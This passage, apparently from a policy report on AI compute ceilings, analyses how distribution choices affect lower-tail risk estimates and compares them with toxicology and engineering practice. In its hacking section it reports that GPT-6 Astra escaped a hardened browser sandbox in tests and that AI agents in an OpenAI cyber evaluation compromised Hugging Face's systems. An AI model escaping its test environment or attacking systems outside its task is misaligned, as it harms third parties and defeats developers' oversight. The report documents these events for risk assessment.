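Post-training makes this worse, since a model that was harmless at release may later become more capable without another large training run. Bengio and colleagues find that capability gains increasingly come from such techniques, including using more computing power for each answer.

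Developers currently keep the evidence up to date by training new models at every level of compute with current methods. Under a ban, this would continue only below the ceiling, and each new run would also test whether the ceiling is low enough. Secret runs would reassure only the developers who conducted them. Barnett concludes that thresholds must come down as algorithms improve, and that governments would probably need to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

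The effect of this drift on accepted risk depends on the tail. Lowering the whole curve by one order of magnitude has the same effect as raising the ceiling by one. At 10^24, before any update for safe runs, the accepted risk rises about fivefold under the lognormal, from 0.5% to 2.7%, and by about a third under the log-Cauchy, from 5.1% to 6.8%. A forecaster who assumes the heavier-tailed log-Cauchy therefore starts with a higher estimate but later revises it by a smaller proportion.

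After a second order of magnitude, both families give the same 10% risk at 10^24, far above a 1% tolerance. Getting there takes just over four years at the slow rate and about 13 months at the fast one.

The same drift gradually reverses the reduction in estimated risk from the soft update. With d = 0.1, the lognormal's risk at 10^24 returns to its original 0.52% after 1.3 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, which takes between eight months and two and a half years. The log-Cauchy's risk returns to its original 5.1% after 3.2 orders of magnitude, so the reduction lasts more than twice as long. These figures assume no new safe runs in the meantime.

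### Whether the onset has already passed for hacking

So far the updates have assumed that nobody has yet trained a dangerous system. For some capabilities that is no longer a safe assumption.

OpenAI rates its models on a scale of cyber capability whose top level is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can qualify for this level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It can also qualify by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at this level, after it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system in OpenAI's tests.

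The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reached a similar conclusion using a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The institute said the results supported OpenAI's rating for both models.

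Progress had been quick. In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to completely solve an easier, weakly defended network, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing safeguards matter little for F, which concerns what a training run can produce, not what its developer lets customers do with it. The missing defenders and the head start matter more, because they leave some doubt about whether the results would hold against real companies.

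The answer changes under a stricter definition of the capability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. So the onset has passed for breaking into a hardened but undefended simulated network, and probably for OpenAI's Critical level, but it had not visibly passed for Irregular's hardest tasks when Astra came out.

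### How much compute the hacking models took

That onset is harder to locate in FLOP because OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run one year after Grok 4 would take about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

But OpenAI has departed from the trend before, with GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, but the total compute can't be determined without the chips' speed and the length of the run. At the full speed of an A100, 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in 37 days and 10^27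 in about a year.

Public estimates of other models' training compute can also be circular. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but it inferred that figure partly from the model's benchmark scores. The estimate therefore cannot serve as independent evidence of how much compute a given capability takes.

Even an exact figure for Astra's training compute would be only an upper bound on the onset for hacking, since OpenAI was not trying to minimize compute. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure does not set a lower bound, because a better training recipe might have succeeded with the same compute.

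An upper bound has the opposite effect to a record of safe runs. If the forecaster had used her five curves for this hacking capability, and then learned that 10^27 FLOP was enough, she would have to remove everything above 10^27 and divide the rest by F(27):

F_new(x) = F(x)/F(27) for x ≤ 27.

The accepted risk at 10^24 would rise from 0.5% to 2.0% under the lognormal and from 5.1% to 28% under the log-Cauchy. The log-Cauchy risk would go from 10 times the lognormal risk to 14 times. She would know that the capability exists but not how far below 10^27 the onset lies, so the shape of the lower tail would matter more than before.

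Algorithmic progress would also let developers reach the capability under a low compute ceiling. If Astra took 10^27 FLOP and Barnett's range applies to hacking, the same capability would need only 10^24 FLOP after 1.7 to 6.3 years. These times are upper limits, because a recipe that needs less compute may already exist.

None of this shows that training compute has passed the onset for superintelligence or for a catastrophe, and MIRI's proposed agreement would let people keep using existing models. The evidence is less clear for biological weapons than for hacking because, as Bengio and colleagues also report, companies testing new models in 2025 could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons. A planner concerned with biological weapons cannot confidently count those models as safe runs or as dangerous ones.

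Hacking also shows why the absence of a catastrophe is a poor test of capability. Before Astra's release, AI agents running an OpenAI cyber evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in response. The harm was real but far from catastrophic, so a forecaster who looked only for catastrophes would have recorded every run up to Astra's as safe. To set a compute ceiling meant to prevent the capability itself, she would need evidence from tests of what the models can do.

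## Why expert forecasts leave the lower tail open

For most dangerous capabilities, no test results show how much training compute it takes for them to appear, so a planner has to rely on what experts believe. In the running example, the lowest quantile the forecaster gave was 10% at 10^26 FLOP. Given only that forecast, the risk at 10^24 FLOP could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

Requiring the distribution to have a sensible shape hardly constrains the lower tail. Suppose hers has a single peak and no probability below one operation. She could still spread the bottom 10% evenly over the 26 orders of magnitude from one operation to 10^26, as a flat tail below the peak. The risk at 10^24 would then be 9.2%, and the 1% ceiling would be 10^2.6, or about 400 operations. This belief is implausible, but her three quantiles don't exclude it.

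### Bounds that need no distribution family

A mean and a standard deviation restrict the tail more than the quantiles do. Write μ for the mean of X and σ for its standard deviation. If X lies at least a distance a below the mean, then for any t ≥ 0 the quantity (μ − X + t)² is at least (a + t)². Its average is σ² + t², and a quantity that is never negative can reach a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level. Therefore

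P(X ≤ μ − a) ≤ (σ² + t²)/(a + t)².

The right-hand side is smallest at t = σ²/a. With a = kσ, this gives Cantelli's inequality:

P(X ≤ μ − kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

With a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 1.56 in log10 FLOP, 10^24 FLOP is 2.56 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability that the onset is at or below it is at most 13%. The probability equals this bound if a forecaster assigns 13% to an onset at 10^24 FLOP and the other 87% to an onset at 10^28.6 FLOP. The bound guarantees a risk of at most 1% only if the ceiling is about 10^12.5 FLOP or lower.

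If a distribution has a single peak on the logarithmic scale and a finite standard deviation, a one-sided version of the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality lowers Cantelli's bound to 4/9 of its value for k of at least √(5/3), or about 1.29. The log-Cauchy is excluded because its standard deviation isn't finite. A mixture of separate hypotheses can have two peaks, and then only Cantelli's bound applies.

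Table 8. What each assumption permits in the running example

| Assumption | Highest risk at 10^24 | Lowest possible 1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The three quantiles | 10% | no lower limit |
| The three quantiles, single peak, nothing below one operation | 9.2% | 10^2.6 |
| Mean 28, standard deviation 1.56 | 13% | 10^12.5 |
| Mean 28, standard deviation 1.56, single peak | 5.9% | 10^17.7 |
| Lognormal | 0.5% | 10^24.4 |

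The third and fourth rows depend on the distribution family more than they appear to. The forecaster never stated a standard deviation, so the figure of 1.56 came from fitting a lognormal to her quantiles. The standard deviation also depends on the lower tail. If she moved 1% of her probability to 10^12 FLOP, her median would hardly change, but her standard deviation would rise from 1.56 to 2.2. To use these bounds properly, she would need to know roughly how much probability lies far below her median, which is what the planner was trying to find out.

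### Family choice in a survey of AI researchers

The nearest thing to a test of how the choice of distribution family affects AI forecasts concerns dates, not compute. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 round of a large survey that asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought this was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within each of three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

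Earlier analysts had fitted a gamma distribution, a two-parameter curve often used for waiting times, to each respondent's three answers, and then averaged the curves. Two parameters can't match three arbitrary points. One respondent thought the event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, an error of a factor of 777 in the odds. Another curve missed a stated 10% by a factor of 13 in the odds, enough to turn 10% into 59% or 0.8%. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. He blamed the fitting rule, which treated an error of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%.

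He then tried a better fitting rule, other standard distribution families such as the Weibull, and flexible curves that pass through all three points, but the aggregate forecast hardly changed.

Both findings can be true because the aggregate is an average of probabilities. The 777-fold error in the odds is an error of only ten percentage points in probability. If 15% of the fits were wrong by ten points in the same direction, the average would shift by 1.5 points, and errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. Adamczewski notes that most of the fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the effect was so small.

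The wording of the question mattered far more. Under the earlier method, the median date was 2047 when the question was about "tasks" and 2116 when it was about "occupations", although the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

None of this justifies confidence in a 1% ceiling. If every respondent's curve gave 1% where it should have given 0.1%, the average would be off by only 0.9 percentage points, even though each estimate was ten times too high.

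The survey has almost no answers with which to check for such errors. Respondents who gave years were never asked about a probability below 10%. Those who gave probabilities could enter any number, but for the ten-year horizon at least 15% of them entered 0% for tasks and at least half did for occupations. A 0% might mean "impossible" or "less than half a percent". Dates also have a clear lower bound, the day of the survey, because the event had not happened by then, but the lower bound for compute is disputed even after many safe training runs.

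The method used to combine experts' forecasts also affects the tail. In Adamczewski's example, one expert gives 0.1% and another gives 10%. Their ordinary average is 5.05%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.0%. An analyst who tolerates a 1% risk would reject the ceiling using the average, but find it right at the limit using the geometric mean. A related method, log-linear pooling, takes a weighted geometric mean of the experts' densities. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, warn that if a single expert assigns zero density to a value, this method makes the group's density zero there too. One expert whose log-uniform distribution starts above the ceiling could therefore reduce the group's estimate of the risk to zero, whatever the others estimated.

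### The lognormal in the AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released a model of when a company would develop a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply. The model supported the group's scenario *AI 2027*. Part of the model used lognormal distributions for two doubling times, which govern how quickly AI improves.

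The commenter Peter Johnson objected that a lognormal greatly exaggerates the chance of extremely short doubling times, and preferred an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance. An inverse Gaussian describes how long a quantity takes to reach a given level when it drifts steadily upwards with random fluctuations, so it is a natural choice for a doubling time. One of the forecasters plotted the two curves together and thought they looked very similar.

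Johnson later concluded that his objection applied only to the wider of the two doubling-time distributions. The forecaster had plotted the narrower one, a lognormal with a mean of 5.4 months and a standard deviation of 2.9. The inverse Gaussian has 0.8% of its probability below the point where that lognormal has 1%, so the two curves are similar. The wider lognormal has its 10% quantile at half a month and its 90% quantile at 18 months, and the matching inverse Gaussian has nearly the same quantiles, at 0.44 and 18.7 months. But the lognormal gives a 1% chance of a doubling time below about three and a half days, while the inverse Gaussian gives only 0.09%.

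The lognormal had the heavier lower tail in this dispute, but it has a lighter lower tail than the log-logistic and the log-Student-t. A planner therefore can't treat it as the optimistic choice without knowing which distribution it is being compared with.

Johnson didn't think swapping the distribution would fix the model. He argued that an inverse Gaussian can sensibly describe a doubling process only if its mean divided by its second parameter is well below 2.9. That ratio is 0.3 for the narrow curve and 6.1 for the wide one. He took this to mean that the assumed uncertainty, rather than any estimate of growth, produced the early dates. His case for the inverse Gaussian also seems to depend on the source of the uncertainty. The distribution is a natural choice if growth itself fluctuates, but less so if growth is steady and the forecaster just doesn't know the rate.

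The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges several errors that Johnson and another critic, titotal, found. In the simpler of the project's two models, fixing them and making some smaller improvements moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The project didn't report how much of the change, if any, came from the distribution family, so we can't tell from this episode how much the lognormal mattered to the final forecast.

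### How well experts judge their own tails

Even a directly stated 1% quantile would be hard to trust. Researchers test experts' quantiles with calibration questions, whose answers are unknown to the experts but which the researchers know or will soon learn. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values fall below her 5% quantiles.

Most experts fail such tests. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered questions from their own fields, mostly by giving 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. A standard statistical test rejected the stated probabilities of about three quarters of the experts at the 5% level.

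That figure may understate how well calibrated the experts are. The test assumes that the questions are independent, but a study's questions might cover the same indicator in several regions, and one surprise can then make many answers wrong at once. In simulations reported in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), the test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%.

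Still, other evidence suggests that experts' ranges are too narrow. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports on 93 experts who gave 75% intervals for four outcomes. Calibrated intervals would contain three of the four outcomes on average, but the experts' intervals contained 1.82.

Similar overconfidence would greatly change the running example. If the errors follow a bell curve and only the width is wrong, intervals that contain an average of 1.82 out of four answers instead of three imply a true spread about 1.9 times the stated one. This would raise the lognormal's spread from 1.56 to about 3.0 orders of magnitude. The accepted risk at 10^24 would then rise from 0.5% to 9%, and the 1% ceiling would fall from 10^24.4 to 10^21.1, a larger drop than switching to the log-Student-t causes. The correction is only illustrative, because four questions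 about one pandemic are weak evidence about the accuracy of AI forecasts.

One remedy for overconfidence is to ask experts for less extreme quantiles. *Health Opportunity Costs* used 80% intervals because experts are typically less overconfident about those. This probably improves the answers, but the fitted curve then determines more of the tail.

Calibration studies also use too few questions to test the lower tail well. The studies that Cooke and his colleagues reviewed used between 7 and 21 calibration questions each. Suppose that true values fall below an expert's stated 1% quantile 5% of the time. Over ten independent questions, there is a 60% chance that none does, compared with 90% if her quantile is right, so a clean record is weak evidence that it is. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two calibrations would take 1,546 judgements.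 Adding related questions helps only up to a point. Calleo shows that if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions provides no more information than about 15 independent ones. A calibrated expert would expect fewer than one of those 15 answers to fall below even her 5% quantile.

*Fat Tails in Human Judgment* examined 73 data sets with more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts, and found that large errors were more frequent than a bell curve would predict. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, also found very fat tails in experts' percentage errors. These findings favour caution, but they don't clearly favour a log-Student-t over a lognormal, because percentage errors also have a fat tail when the logarithm of the error follows a wide bell curve.

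### How Cooke's method fills in the tail

Roger Cooke's classical model, the method behind those 49 studies, gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. The analyst still has to decide how to turn each expert's quantiles into a full distribution, even though the model doesn't fit a lognormal or any other named family to them.

In Cooke's *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, the analyst first picks a background scale, uniform or log-uniform, and the method spreads the probability between neighbouring quantiles as evenly as possible on that scale. The analyst then sets a range by taking the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles, and the true value if known, and extending it at both ends by a percentage of its width, commonly 10%.

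The forecaster's quantiles of 10^26, 10^28 and 10^30 FLOP span four orders of magnitude, so on a log-uniform scale an extension of 10% moves the bottom of the range from 10^26 to 10^25.6. The lowest 10% of the probability lies between those two values, which puts the 1% ceiling at 10^25.64 and the risk at 10^24 at zero. With an extension of 100%, the same quantiles give a range starting at 10^22, a 1% ceiling of 10^22.4 and a 5% risk at 10^24.

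On a uniform scale, ten percent of the interval's width is about 10^29 FLOP, so the bottom of the range falls below zero. If the analyst cuts the range off at zero, the 1% ceiling is 10^25 FLOP and the risk at 10^24 FLOP is 0.1%.

Other experts' answers can also change an expert's tail. If a second expert gives 10^20 FLOP as his 10% quantile, the common range on the log-uniform scale, with a 10% extension, starts at 10^19. The risk at 10^24 FLOP under the first expert's distribution then rises from zero to 7%, even though her answers haven't changed.

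This matters little for the method's usual purpose. Cooke needs a common background to compare how informative the experts are, and he chose a score that is insensitive to tails. But a planner who read a 1% ceiling off the combined distribution would be using a part of it that the experts were never asked about and that the calibration questions barely test.

### One onset per capability

Each capability has only one onset at a given date, and even finding it wouldn't say much about which curve had been right.

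Suppose the forecaster had applied her five curves to some capability, and researchers then established that its onset was exactly 10^24 FLOP. This would rule out the log-uniform, which has nothing below 10^25.5. But it would barely favor the heavy-tailed curves over the lognormal, since an onset at 10^24 is at most 1.5 times as likely under any of them. An onset at her median would be only 1.2 times as likely under the log-Student-t as under the lognormal. Strong evidence for a heavy tail would require a very low onset. An onset at 10^22 is 23 times as likely under the log-Student-t as under the lognormal, but even under the log-Student-t, the chance of an onset that low is only 0.8%.

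Pooling data on several capabilities would only slowly distinguish the lognormal from the log-Student-t. Suppose forecasters stated accurate quantiles in advance for many unrelated capabilities, and researchers later located every onset exactly. Favouring the correct distribution by 20 to 1 would take roughly 75 onsets on average if it were the lognormal, but only about ten if it were the log-Student-t, with one or two outliers supplying most of the evidence.

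Real onsets would be much less informative. A successful training run gives only an upper bound on the onset, as with the hacking models. The onsets for hacking, weapons and automated research also aren't independent, because they depend on many of the same algorithms. Measuring one capability again a few years later wouldn't provide an independent case either, because the new onset would mostly be the old one minus the compute saved by better algorithms.

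Recruiting more forecasters doesn't provide more onsets to learn from. Forecasters read the same papers, so their average can converge on a shared mistake. It also may not converge at all. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) uses simulated data to show that averages of samples from fat-tailed distributions can fail to settle down as more samples are added.

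## How toxicology and engineering handle the same extrapolation

Toxicologists have long faced a problem like the planner's when they estimate what dose of a carcinogen harms almost nobody from experiments at doses that harm many. Unlike a compute forecaster, they can observe how hundreds of animals respond, but their estimates of the lower tail still differ by orders of magnitude depending on the formula they use.

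### Thresholds in animals

One standard approach, set out in the National Academies' *Problems of Risk Estimation*, assumes that each animal responds to any dose at or above its tolerance and to no smaller dose. Tolerances vary between animals, so the probability that a randomly chosen animal responds to a dose D is the share of animals whose tolerance is at or below D. The dose-response curve is therefore the cumulative distribution of tolerances, just as F is the cumulative distribution of danger-onset compute.

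Two of the usual formulas are the probit model, which assumes a lognormal distribution of tolerances, and the logit model, which assumes a log-logistic one. Toxicologists describe a probit curve by its slope, 1/s, in probits (standard deviations) per tenfold change in dose, where s is the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of tolerance.

The one-hit model comes from radiation research and has no tolerances. It assumes that a single hit on a single target in the body is enough to cause cancer, and that the average number of hits is proportional to the dose. If that average is λD and hits occur independently, the probability of at least one is

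P(D) = 1 − exp(−λD).

For small doses, the risk is almost exactly λD, so a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk. With a log-logistic curve, the risk also falls by a constant factor with each tenfold reduction in dose, but that factor depends on the data.

The National Academies found no theoretical reason to prefer either a normal or a logistic distribution of log tolerances, and little justification for using any tolerance distribution for cancer.

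### One experiment and three safe doses

Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, reanalysed an experiment in which mice received one injection of methylcholanthrene, a potent carcinogen, at one of 12 doses. None of the 158 mice at the four lowest doses developed tumours, and all 83 at the four highest did. Table 9 compares the results at the four middle doses with maximum-likelihood fits of the three models to the data from all 12 doses.

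Table 9. Mice with tumours at six of the 12 doses, and the share each fitted curve predicts

| Dose (mg) | Observed | Lognormal | Log-logistic | One-hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0039 | 0 of 19 | 2% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.0078 | 3 of 17 (18%) | 11% | 10% | 19% |
| 0.0156 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 33% | 32% | 34% |
| 0.0312 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 64% | 65% | 57% |
| 0.0625 | 17 of 21 (81%) | 88% | 89% | 81% |
| 0.125 | 21 of 21 (100%) | 97% | 97% | 97% |

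The data are only about twice as likely under the lognormal as under the log-logistic, which is weak evidence for the lognormal. The one-hit curve fits somewhat worse, since it predicts 4.4 tumours among the 158 mice that had none. If it were correct, the chance of seeing no tumours in that group would be about 1%.

Table 10. Dose in milligrams at which each fitted curve reaches a given risk

| Risk | Lognormal | Log-logistic | One-hit |
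|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0074 | 0.0077 | 0.0039 |
| 1% | 0.0030 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |
| One in a million | 0.00036 | 0.000025 | 0.000000037 |

At a risk of 10%, the doses from the three models are within a factor of two of each other. At a risk of one in a million, the lognormal dose is 14 times the log-logistic dose and almost 10,000 times the one-hit dose. This "safe" lognormal dose is higher than the lowest dose in the experiment, 0.000244 mg. No mouse developed a tumour at that lowest dose, but there were too few mice to distinguish a risk of one in a million from a risk of one in a hundred.

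Regulators have met the same disagreement with other chemicals. The National Academies fitted a lognormal and a log-logistic curve to data on how much a dioxin shrank the thymus, an immune organ, in rats. At the daily intake then considered acceptable, the lognormal predicted a reduction of 0.0004% in male rats and the log-logistic 0.02%, 50 times as much. In female rats the predictions were 0.19% and 0.87%. In 1993 the National Academies found that tumour data for the pesticide chlordane and the pollutant benzo[a]pyrene were consistent both with no added risk at the lowest dose tested and with an added risk of 2% to 6%.

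Risk estimates can remain very uncertain even after choosing a family of curves. For hexachlorophene, a disinfectant that caused brain lesions in rats, the National Academies used only a log-logistic curve. Their best estimate of the risk at the acceptable intake was 3.3 in 100,000, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3 in 100 million to 9.5%.

### Mantel and Bryan's shallow slope

Very small risks are impractical to test directly. Mantel and Bryan calculated that showing a risk to be below one in 100 million, with 99% assurance, would take about 460 million tumour-free mice. They proposed extrapolating with a deliberately too-shallow slope instead of the one that fits the data.

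Suppose that none of 100 mice develops a tumour at some dose. The method has three steps:

1. Find the highest risk P that is consistent with this result at 99% assurance. Solving (1 − P)^100 = 0.01 gives 4.5%.
2. Convert both this risk and the target of one in 100 million into standard deviations on a bell curve. They lie at −1.695 and −5.612, which are 3.917 apart.
3. Assume that risk falls by one standard deviation for every tenfold reduction in dose. The safe dose is then the tested dose divided by 10^3.917, or about 8,300.

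With 1,000 tumour-free mice, the divisor drops to about 1,000, so a manufacturer can get a higher permitted dose by testing more thoroughly. Mantel and Bryan chose a slope of one probit per tenfold increase in dose because the slopes they knew of were steeper: 10 to 50 for many poisons, about three for antibiotics and about two for some viruses. The true curve doesn't have to be lognormal, as long as its average slope between the tested dose and the safe one is at least one.

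For methylcholanthrene, the method gives a safe dose of 9 × 10^−8 mg per mouse, which Mantel and Bryan described as virtually zero. But if the one-hit curve in Table 9 were correct, the risk at that dose would be about 2.4 in a million, or 240 times the intended level. The risks differ because the one-hit curve is nearly a straight line at low doses, and even a shallow lognormal eventually falls faster than that as the dose decreases.

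### Points of departure, straight lines and safety factors

Regulators mostly responded by fitting curves only where they have data. Since 2005, the US Environmental Protection Agency has assessed carcinogens in two steps. An assessor first fits a curve and uses it to find a *point of departure*, a dose near the bottom of the observed range, such as the lower confidence limit on the dose that gives 10% of animals tumours. Below that point, the assessor stops using the curve and draws a straight line to zero risk at zero dose, unless evidence about how the chemical works supports another shape.

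Crump (1984) had proposed the benchmark dose, an early version of the first step, and noted that it avoids much of the dependence on the model. Straight lines from the three 10% doses in Table 10 reach a risk of one in a million at 7.4, 7.7 and 3.9 hundred-millionths of a milligram. These estimates differ twofold, instead of almost 10,000-fold, but only because all three assume a straight line below the 10% dose.

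There is a biological argument for the line. Some tumours occur without the chemical, and Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976), in *Fundamental carcinogenic processes*, considered what happens if the chemical adds to the process that causes them. Suppose that this background process is equivalent to a dose D₀. The extra risk from a small additional dose D is

P(D₀ + D) − P(D₀) ≈ P′(D₀) · D,

which is proportional to D for almost any smooth curve P, including a lognormal. The steep lower tail no longer matters, because the background has already moved everyone past it.

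Straight-line extrapolation isn't always cautious. In *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981) found that a 30-fold reduction in a carcinogen reduced its effect only threefold when a second, tumour-promoting treatment followed it. Almost all the doses tested had nearly saturated the response. A straight line from the larger doses would have understated the risk at very low doses by a factor of ten or more.

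For harms other than cancer, regulators traditionally set limits by dividing a dose with no observed effect by a safety factor. The factor was usually 100, the product of ten for differences between animals and people and ten for differences among people. The National Academies criticised this approach because small studies are less likely to detect an effect, so they tend to find higher no-effect doses. A manufacturer could therefore get a higher limit by testing less thoroughly, the opposite of the incentive under Mantel and Bryan's method.

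*Statistics vs safety factors* (Weil, 1972) preferred a safety factor even for cancer and recommended a limit of 1/5,000 of the lowest dose that had an effect. For methylcholanthrene, that limit would be about 1.6 × 10^−6 mg. The estimated risk at that dose is practically zero under the fitted lognormal and about 4 in 100,000 under the one-hit curve, so the safety factor gives a usable limit, but the risk at that limit remains unknown.

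Other regulators fit several models. *Application of Benzo(a)pyrene and Coal Tar Tumor Dose–Response Data* describes an Australian method that does this to avoid the bias of relying on one. It also notes that data sets for carcinogens often have just three or four points. A forecaster who supplies three quantiles provides about as many. The European Food Safety Authority made averaging over models its preferred method in 2017 and moved to a Bayesian version in 2022. A planner could also try averaging over distribution families.

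### The straight line applied to compute

The imaginary forecaster's 10% quantile, 10^26 FLOP, can serve as a point of departure. A straight line from there to zero risk at zero compute gives a risk of 1% at 10^25 FLOP and 0.1% at 10^24 FLOP. If the accepted risk is 1%, the compute ceiling could be as high as 10^25 FLOP.

This default is much less cautious for compute than it usually is for chemicals. The forecaster's lognormal gives 2.7% at 10^25 and 0.5% at 10^24. All three heavy-tailed curves give more, and only the log-uniform gives less. The line is more cautious than the lognormal only below about 10^19.6 FLOP, the point at which both give a risk of around four in 100 million.

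The reason is the width of the distributions. In the methylcholanthrene experiment, the fitted lognormal has a standard deviation of 0.38 orders of magnitude, so as the dose decreases, the risk soon falls much faster than a straight line. The forecaster's distribution has a standard deviation of 1.56 orders of magnitude. Mantel and Bryan's slope of one, which is deliberately shallow for mice, is also too steep for her distribution because it implies a standard deviation of only one order of magnitude. Starting from her 10% quantile, it would put the 1% ceiling at 10^24.96 FLOP, above the lognormal's 10^24.4.

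In toxicology, background cancer can justify a straight line because a dose of carcinogen may add to a process that already produces tumours. This argument doesn't carry over to AI either, because there is no background amount of compute already producing dangerous systems for a training run to add to. Without that argument, the straight line is one more assumption about the shape of the lower tail.

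### The concentration that harms 5% of species

Ecologists who set limits for water pollution extrapolate less far. They use a *species sensitivity distribution*, in which each species has its own threshold, often the concentration that kills half the animals in a test. They fit a curve to these thresholds and estimate the HC5, the concentration that exceeds the thresholds of 5% of species.

*Comparison of model-averaging and single-distribution approaches to estimating species sensitivity distributions* (Iwasaki and Yanagihara, 2025) tested how much the choice of distribution matters. For each of 35 chemicals with data on more than 50 species, the study took a reference HC5 directly from the full data set. It then drew 15 species at random, fitted five distribution families, and compared the estimates with the reference, repeating this 1,000 times per chemical.

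The lognormal, the log-logistic and the Burr type III, a flexible relative of the log-logistic, performed about equally well. On average, the median lognormal estimate was about 20% above the reference, but 95% of the estimates fell between about a quarter of the reference and six times it. The estimates depended more on which 15 species were sampled than on which of these three curves the analyst fitted. Averaging over all five families did no better, with a typical range from a sixth of the reference to five times it.

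The choice of distribution matters more further into the lower tail, as it did with the forecaster's curves. For the concentration that harms 1% of species, the Burr curve tended to give lower estimates than model averaging, but the lognormal and log-logistic curves did not. Even at 5%, the Weibull and gamma curves often gave much lower estimates than the others.

The distribution that best fit the full data did not always estimate the tail most accurately. For the insecticide dimethoate, the Weibull distribution fit best overall, but the gamma distribution's median estimate was closest to the reference HC5.

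The largest errors came from data with two clusters. Water fleas are far more sensitive to the industrial chemical aniline than most other species are, and the median estimates for aniline were four to eight times too high. Iwasaki and Yanagihara think this happened when the random sample left out water fleas. A compute forecaster who overlooks one route to a dangerous system that needs unusually little compute would also produce an estimate that is too high, and switching from one smooth curve to another wouldn't reveal the error.

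### Agreed distributions in structural engineering

Structural engineers work with much smaller probabilities. A beam fails when its load reaches its strength, so the probability of failure depends on the lower tail of strength and the upper tail of load, but tests mostly reveal the middle of each distribution. Suppose an engineer knows the load exactly and models strength with a lognormal distribution that gives a one-in-a-million chance of failure. A log-logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation on the logarithmic scale gives a chance of about 1 in 5,500, or 180 times as high.

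The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, which publishes a model code for such calculations, warns in its *Annex C* that results can be very sensitive to the tail, which depends mainly on the type of distribution. *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990* likewise found that the safety level achieved under the European building standard depends strongly on the statistical models.

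The committee handles this partly by convention. JCSS's *Reliability* tells engineers to calculate failure probabilities with standardised types of distribution, and to test any other choice against representative data. *Annex C* suggests a lognormal for many material properties and extreme-value distributions for the largest loads. Two engineers who follow the convention can compare their designs, even if neither failure probability is literally correct.

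If several distributions fit equally well, the JCSS recommends choosing the one that implies the lowest reliability, which for strength means one with a heavy lower tail. This works because the engineer has already used experience and physical knowledge to narrow the candidates to a short list. The rule would select the log-Cauchy from the forecaster's five curves, giving a ceiling of 21 million operations.

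More tests of ordinary beams wouldn't necessarily reveal the tail, because it can follow different rules from the centre. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) gives the example of a material that stretches in proportion to the force on it until it reaches its elastic limit. Extending this straight-line relationship beyond the limit gives the wrong answer, however precisely an engineer measured it below the limit. Ordinary lifetimes are also poor evidence about early failures. In *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019), a data set of 124 battery lifetimes contained very little information about the tails.

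Engineers do have a long record of structures that stood or fell. Ditlevsen and Madsen argue in *Structural Reliability Methods* (2005) that theory alone can't determine how large a safety margin should be, and that it has to be judged from builders' accumulated experience.

### Why AI planners can't copy these methods

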